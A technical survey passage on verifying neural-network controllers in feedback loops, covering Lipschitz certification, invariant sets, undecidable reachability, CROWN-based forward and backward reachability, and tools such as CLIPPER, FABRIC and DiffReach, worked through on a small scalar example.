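| LipSDP or GLipSDP, multipliers 4, 1.8 and 3.3 | 2.27 | [−0.11, 3.11] |
| True Lipschitz constant | 2.24 | [−0.08, 3.08] |

Even the true Lipschitz constant gives a wider range than [1, 3], which DeepSDP's inequalities proved exactly. A Lipschitz bound covers the whole disc around the box and allows for the output changing at its maximum rate in every direction. In this network, the output changes fastest along (2, −1), which does not point towards a corner of the box. The bound gets looser as the number of inputs grows, because a box that extends ε in each of n directions has corners at a distance of ε√n from its centre. For a 784-pixel image, this distance is 28ε.

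In return, a single Lipschitz bound γ works for every input set, whereas DeepSDP has to solve new semidefinite programs for each set. Once γ is computed, certifying an input takes one evaluation of the network. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues show that if a classifier's score for the correct class exceeds every other score by at least m, no disturbance shorter than m/(√2 γ) can change the classification. The LipLT paper uses a separate Lipschitz bound for the difference between each pair of scores, and trains the network to increase the distance over which its classification provably stays the same.

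## Networks inside a feedback loop

A controller network runs many times. It reads the state of a physical system, which control engineers call the plant, and chooses a command. The plant moves, and the network reads the new state. If x_t is the plant's state at time t, the loop is

u_t = N(x_t), x_{t+1} = P(x_t, u_t).

A feedback loop containing a network has two nested kinds of step. Within the network N, each layer runs once, and the width may change at every layer. The loop repeats the same map F(x) = P(x, N(x)), where P is the plant, and this map always takes n numbers to n numbers. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers plants that are themselves ReLU networks. The input layer of such a plant holds the state and the command, the output layer holds the next state, and the hidden layers can have any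 width.

The following loop is small enough to analyze by hand. The plant is x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t, so without a controller the state doubles at every step. The controller is the network

u = −1.5 relu(x) + 1.5 relu(−x),

with one input, two hidden units and one output. It computes −1.5x, so the loop halves the state at every step.

### What a fixed dimension restores

Because F maps the state space to itself, it can have fixed points, invariant sets and long-run stability, which have no meaning for layers of changing width. In the scalar loop, 0 is a fixed point, every interval [−r, r] is invariant, and every trajectory converges to 0.

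A system that starts in an invariant set with no unsafe states stays safe for unlimited time. To show that a set is invariant, a verifier only has to bound the states reachable from it in one step of the loop, and an over-approximation is enough if it stays inside the set.

Li and colleagues look for control invariant sets, in which every state has at least one permitted command that keeps the next state in the set. Their algorithm divides the state space into small boxes and starts with those inside the safe region. It then uses interval bounds and mixed-integer programs to repeatedly remove boxes from which it cannot guarantee a return to the remaining set. There are finitely many boxes, so the removals must stop, and whatever remains is control invariant. If the grid is too coarse, the algorithm may remove every box. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of state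 variables. With 100 divisions per variable, four variables give 100 million boxes. To save memory, Li and colleagues start with larger boxes and divide them only where necessary.

### Unlimited time and undecidability

No algorithm can decide, for every feedback loop, whether the state ever reaches a given set. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove this for ReLU controllers even when the plant is trivial, P(x, u) = u, so the controller's output becomes the next state.

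The proof uses two-counter machines, which are programs with two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a nonzero counter, or jump to another line if a counter is 0. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it eventually stops.

The loop's state is (c₀, c₁, p), where c₀ and c₁ are the counters and p is the current line number. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction. To detect whether the program is at line ℓ, the network can compute q = relu(p − ℓ + 1) and then

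a = relu(q − 2 relu(q − 1)),

which is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 for every other whole number. An instruction to increase c₀ adds a to both c₀ and p, so it has no effect unless the program is at that line. For a jump, relu(a − c₀) is 1 only if the program is at that line and c₀ is 0, and the network uses this number to change p.

For example, suppose line 0 adds 1 to c₀, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if c₁ is 0, and line 2 stops. The states are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1) and so on, and p never reaches 2. This is easy to see for this program, but a method that could decide whether p reaches the stopping line in any program would solve the halting problem for two-counter machines.

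The construction needs only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting point. Schilling and Zimmermann also build a version with one wide hidden layer, in which the loop computes one layer of the original network per time step. One pass through the original network therefore takes seven time steps, and this version needs more inputs and outputs.

A ReLU network has only finitely many on/off patterns, so reachability in a single pass is decidable, though NP-complete, and the theorem does not apply. The same holds for any fixed number T of time steps if the plant is also a ReLU network, because T copies of the loop form one larger feedforward network. Reachability becomes undecidable only when the number of steps has no limit.

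For some plants, including those that switch between finitely many linear maps, reachability is semi-decidable. An algorithm that checks zero steps, then one, then two, and so on will eventually find any reachable target, but it will run forever if the target is unreachable. A control invariant set can prove some targets unreachable, but no method can do this for every unreachable target. Most tools therefore analyze the loop over a fixed number of steps.

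### Keeping the state and the command together

The plant's next state depends on both the current state and a command computed from it. A verifier that bounds the two separately loses this dependence. In the scalar loop with x in [−1, 1], interval bound propagation puts u in [−1.5, 1.5], which is exact. But adding this interval to the one for 2x gives [−3.5, 3.5] for the next state, when the true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. The computed interval includes the case where x = 1 and u = 1.5, although the network gives that command only at x = −1. With repeated calculation, the computed interval grows by a factor of 3.5 at every step, while the true range halves.

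Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid this by using CROWN to bound the command by linear functions of the state. For the scalar loop, CROWN's usual choice of slopes gives

−2.25x − 0.75 ≤ u ≤ −2.25x + 0.75.

Adding 2x to all three parts of the inequality puts the next state between −0.25x − 0.75 and −0.25x + 0.75, which is within [−1, 1]. This is just enough to prove that [−1, 1] is invariant. If both ReLUs use the best lower slope, 5/6, the next state lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. The bounds then shrink by a quarter at every step, which proves that the state converges to 0, although it actually converges faster than the bounds do.

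Everett and colleagues apply this to linear plants with several state variables, sensor noise and disturbances, and extend it to polynomial plants. Their bounds are looser than those of an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, but take far less time to compute. Some of the saved time can be used to divide the initial set into smaller pieces. With this division, they report a fivefold reduction in overestimation in 150 times less computation. They also analyzed a system with 270 state variables.

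### Many time steps as one network

Boxing the state after every time step loses precision in the same way as boxing it after every layer (see the rotated square in the first section). If a loop rotates the plane by 45 degrees at every step, boxing after each of two steps turns [−1, 1]² into [−2, 2]², while applying the composed map gives [−1, 1]². After eight steps, a full turn, the box is 16 times as wide as the true set.

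*One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) compares recursive and one-shot analysis for loops in which the whole map F is a network. Recursive analysis bounds the state after one step, then uses that bound as the input set for the next step. One-shot analysis connects t copies of the network in series and bounds the state at time t directly from the initial set. For t = 2, a network with layers of width 4, 100, 100 and 4 becomes one with widths 4, 100, 100, 4, 100, 100 and 4, and each further time step adds layers of width 100, 100 and 4.

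Chen and colleagues found that one-shot analysis can be looser than step-by-step analysis, which boxes the state after each step. They trained a ReLU network to imitate a two-dimensional oscillator and bounded it with two kinds of linear bounds. One-shot analysis was tighter with bounds carried backwards from the output, as in CROWN, but looser with bounds carried forwards from the input. This is probably because forward bounds build up a gap between their lower and upper functions, and later layers cannot cancel this error. Boxing the state replaces the accumulated gap with new variables that the analysis can track through the next layers.

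#### When one-shot analysis is at least as tight

Chen and colleagues prove that one-shot analysis is never looser for methods they call separable. A separable method describes each layer by constraints on its inputs and outputs, with no auxiliary variables shared between layers, and then finds the extreme outputs that satisfy all the constraints. Mixed-integer programs, linear programs with the triangle relaxation, and CROWN are all separable.

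The proof compares the candidate trajectories in the two analyses. Any trajectory that satisfies all the constraints of the connected network also passes through every intermediate set that the recursive method computes, so it is a candidate in the recursive analysis too. But the recursive analysis also allows trajectories that start a step from a point in the box that no earlier step could reach. It searches a larger set, so its bounds cannot be tighter.

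This argument assumes that both analyses use the same constraints for each layer. CROWN chooses its lower slopes from the units' input ranges, which can differ between the two analyses, so the guarantee strictly applies to CROWN only when the slopes are fixed. One-shot analysis may also bring no improvement. Interval bound propagation already boxes every layer, so connecting the copies changes nothing. With a single state variable, as in the scalar loop, a separable method loses nothing by recording an interval after each step.

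Recursive analysis can lose less precision by using a more detailed shape than a box. For the rotation, adding four diagonal half-planes to the four sides of the box is enough to represent the square exactly after every step. In the oscillator test, going from four half-planes to eight also narrowed the gap between the two analyses. But each additional half-plane requires solving another optimization problem, and the directions are hard to choose in high dimensions.

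#### The cart-pole tests

Chen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs to imitate a cart balancing a pole, together with its controller. Each step represents 0.05 seconds. With linear programs, the recursive bounds became far too wide within 8 steps, while the one-shot bounds were still informative after 30. The one-shot analysis took much more computation, needing 161.3 seconds for 8 steps compared with 3.1 seconds for the recursive analysis.

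In a second test, separate networks represented the controller and the nonlinear part of the plant, and a disturbance acted at every step. CROWN's one-shot bounds were again tighter but took longer to compute (2.22 seconds compared with 1.01). After three steps, the bounds from both analyses became too loose to be useful. Chen and colleagues recommend connecting as many steps as time and memory allow.

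### Working backwards from a target

Forward analysis can fail when trajectories separate. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others. A single convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle, even if the robot never hits it. Backward analysis instead finds the states that lead to the obstacle and checks whether any of them is a permitted starting state.

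*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) distinguishes two sets of earlier states. The backreachable set contains every state from which *some* permitted command leads to the target, while the backprojection set contains only the states from which the network's own command does. We want the backprojection set, but it is hard to compute because a network generally has no inverse (see the earlier section on preimages).

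For a linear plant, the method first computes a box around the backreachable set without using the network. It then runs CROWN forwards on this box to obtain linear bounds on the command. Finally, it solves linear programs to find the states in the box from which some command within these bounds reaches the target.

In the scalar loop, suppose the target is [0.5, 1] and commands range over [−3, 3]. The backreachable set is [−1.25, 2], while the true backprojection set is [1, 2]. CROWN's bounds over the whole interval [−1.25, 2] are too loose to exclude any of it. But the method can also split the interval at 0, which makes both ReLUs linear in each half, and the linear programs then return exactly [1, 2].

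Repeating these steps gives sets for earlier times, but the errors accumulate here too. An additional round of linear programs that connects the time steps reduced the overestimate by up to 88 percent. Rober and colleagues used the method to prove that a ground robot avoids an obstacle in a case where forward tools failed.

#### Meeting in the middle

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, combine both directions for nonlinear plants with ReLU controllers. Their program divides the horizon into F forward steps and B backward steps. The forward part over-approximates the states at time F. What the backward part must compute depends on the property:

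- To prove that the system avoids unsafe states, it needs a set that contains *every* state from which the system might become unsafe within B steps. The forward set at time F must not overlap it, and the earlier forward sets must avoid the unsafe states themselves.
- To prove that the system reaches a goal, it needs a set that contains *only* states from which the goal is certain. The forward set at time F must lie inside it.

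For the avoid property, the program encloses the plant's nonlinear functions between piecewise linear surfaces and solves mixed-integer programs to find a box around the dangerous states. It then recomputes the surfaces on this smaller box, where they fit more closely, and repeats. On a model of an aircraft's attitude, its boxes had less than 1/2,900 the volume of those from HyBReach-MILP, an earlier tool that often ran out of time.

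For the goal property, the best of three variants samples points from such a box and keeps those from which the system is certain to reach the goal. It then looks for the largest box inside their convex hull. Sampling doesn't prove that every point in this box leads to the goal, so a forward analysis has to confirm it.

The table gives running times in seconds for the largest controllers. Forward analysis checks both properties in one run, so its time should be compared with the sum of the two FABRIC times.

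| System | Steps, forward + backward | Forward only | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuated cart | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Aircraft attitude | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

By this measure, FABRIC was 3.7 times faster on the unicycle, about half as fast on the aircraft and much slower on the cart. It is unclear how best to divide the horizon between forward and backward steps. Akinwande and colleagues always ran at least three quarters of the steps forwards because backward steps usually take more work. They left a systematic search for the best division to later research.

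### Branch and bound through time

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues present CLIPPER, a program that applies linear bounds with branch and bound to nonlinear plants. The main obstacle is that CROWN needs a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound for every nonlinear function, and a plant's functions may depend on several variables. CLIPPER first encloses each plant function between piecewise linear surfaces on a grid. It then places one plane below the lower surface and one above the upper surface, and it can optimize the planes' slopes as α-CROWN does. A backward pass can then run through both the controller and the plant, across all time steps.

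By default, CLIPPER analyzes the loop recursively, using boxes. If a check fails at some step, it recomputes that step's set with linear bounds that reach back to the initial state. If the result is still too loose, it splits the problem on either a controller neuron or the range of a state variable at any time step.

Splitting at a later time takes more preparation than splitting the initial set. The planes that enclose the plant hold only over the boxes CLIPPER used to compute them, so each piece needs new boxes for all later steps. The extra work was worthwhile in the two systems that Akinwande and colleagues tested. With the same number of pieces, splitting at any time gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the initial set, and took 15 to 25 percent longer.

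#### Results on the ARCH-COMP benchmarks

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, and one of its categories covers neural controllers. Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER and five other tools on the 12 problems in the 2025 category. Their runs were unofficial and replaced the continuous plants with discrete-time versions, so the ranking may differ from the competition's.

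CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, followed by CORA with 8 and immrax, an interval tool that runs on graphics processors, with 7. The other three tools, including the mixed-integer tool OvertPoly, solved 4 each. Four of the properties are false, and a tool counted as solving one of these if it computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true properties. The table shows times in seconds for some of the problems.

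| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | failed | 3,941 |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | failed | 20.0 | not supported |
| Airplane (false property) | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | failed | 61.1 | not supported |
| Navigation, second controller | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | failed | not supported |
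| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | failed | failed | failed | not supported |

CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and on both navigation problems. In these systems, the set of states rotates as the vehicle turns. CORA's zonotopes can rotate with it, while CLIPPER returns a box at every step and needs more splitting to compensate. CORA also produced the smallest sets on six problems, compared with two for CLIPPER, but it failed on the airplane and the aircraft attitude problem, which have more state variables. No tool solved the quadrotor or a spacecraft docking problem.

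### Taylor models joined to CROWN

One-shot analysis becomes slower as the horizon grows. An alternative is to keep the recursion but pass more information than a box from each step to the next. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* presents DiffReach, a tool that represents the state as a linear Taylor model, c + Az plus an interval remainder. Here z refers to the initial state, so the set at each step is still expressed in terms of where the trajectory started.

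Earlier tools that combined Taylor models with CROWN usually converted the Taylor model to a box before analyzing the network. DiffReach instead adds the model, written as c + Az + r, to the front of the network as an extra linear layer. The layer's inputs, z and the remainder r, both range over boxes, as CROWN requires. DiffReach also forces CROWN's lower and upper bounds to have the same slope, so together they form a linear Taylor model of the command that the plant's analysis can use directly.

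For the scalar loop, bounding both ReLUs with parallel lines of slope ½ gives u = −1.5x + e, with e in [−0.75, 0.75]. The next state is 0.5x + e, which lies in [−1.25, 1.25]. This is wider than CROWN's [−1, 1], but much narrower than the [−3.5, 3.5] from converting the command to an interval.

In a test with 128 random starting boxes and a network plant with three hidden layers of 96 units, DiffReach bounded ten steps about 100 times faster than CROWN run jointly over all the steps, but CROWN's sets were slightly tighter. The number of state variables had little effect on DiffReach's speed. The analysis took 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor with 12 variables and 0.20 seconds for six coupled quadrotors with 72 variables. For the six quadrotors, the position bounds after 100 steps were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range found by sampling.

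The errors still grow over long horizons. With a quadrotor controller in continuous time, 42 percent of the computed sets became infinitely large when the horizon was five times the usual length. Splitting the ranges of the roll, pitch and yaw variables reduced that share to 24 percent.

DiffReach's bounds are differentiable, so training can penalize large reachable sets over several time steps. A robot can also use the bounds to compare candidate action sequences while planning. If the plant is a learned model, the guarantee applies to that model and doesn't account for its errors.

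### Controllers with memory

The controllers so far choose a command from the current state alone. A recurrent network also keeps hidden values from one time step to the next. In Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, both the plant model and the controller are recurrent ReLU networks. Layer k at time t computes

h_t(k) = relu(V(k) h_{t−1}(k) + W(k) h_t(k−1) + b(k)).

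This formula combines steps through time with steps through layers. V(k) is square because it connects a layer to itself at the previous time step, while W(k) can be rectangular because it connects two different layers.

The method represents sets as hybrid zonotopes. These are zonotopes whose coefficients must satisfy linear equations, with some coefficients restricted to −1 or 1. A binary coefficient can encode whether a ReLU is on or off, so a single hybrid zonotope can represent the exact, nonconvex reachable set.

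Zhang and Xu store all pairs (x₁, x_t) of an initial state and the state it leads to at time t, rather than only the states at time t. If we restrict x₁ to the initial set and collect the values of x_t, we get the forward reachable set. If we restrict x_t to a target set and collect the values of x₁, we get the backward reachable set without having to invert the network. For the scalar loop after one step, the pairs are (x, x/2), and restricting the second entry to [0.5, 1] gives the initial states [1, 2].

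The exact representation grows with the number of ReLUs that can switch, counted over all layers and time steps. Each one adds one binary coefficient, four continuous coefficients and three equations. Even finding the exact range of one state variable requires solving two mixed-integer programs, which become harder as the number of binary coefficients increases.

The user can control this growth by limiting the number of binary coefficients. The program ranks the switching ReLUs by the area of their triangle relaxation, −lu/2, where l and u are the bounds on the ReLU's input. It represents those with the largest triangles exactly and uses the triangle for the rest. Raising the limit never makes the set larger, and a high enough limit makes it exact. Zhang and Xu illustrate this on a recurrent network with ten hidden units, trained to imitate a simple controlled system. The set computed after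 five steps shrinks as the limit rises.
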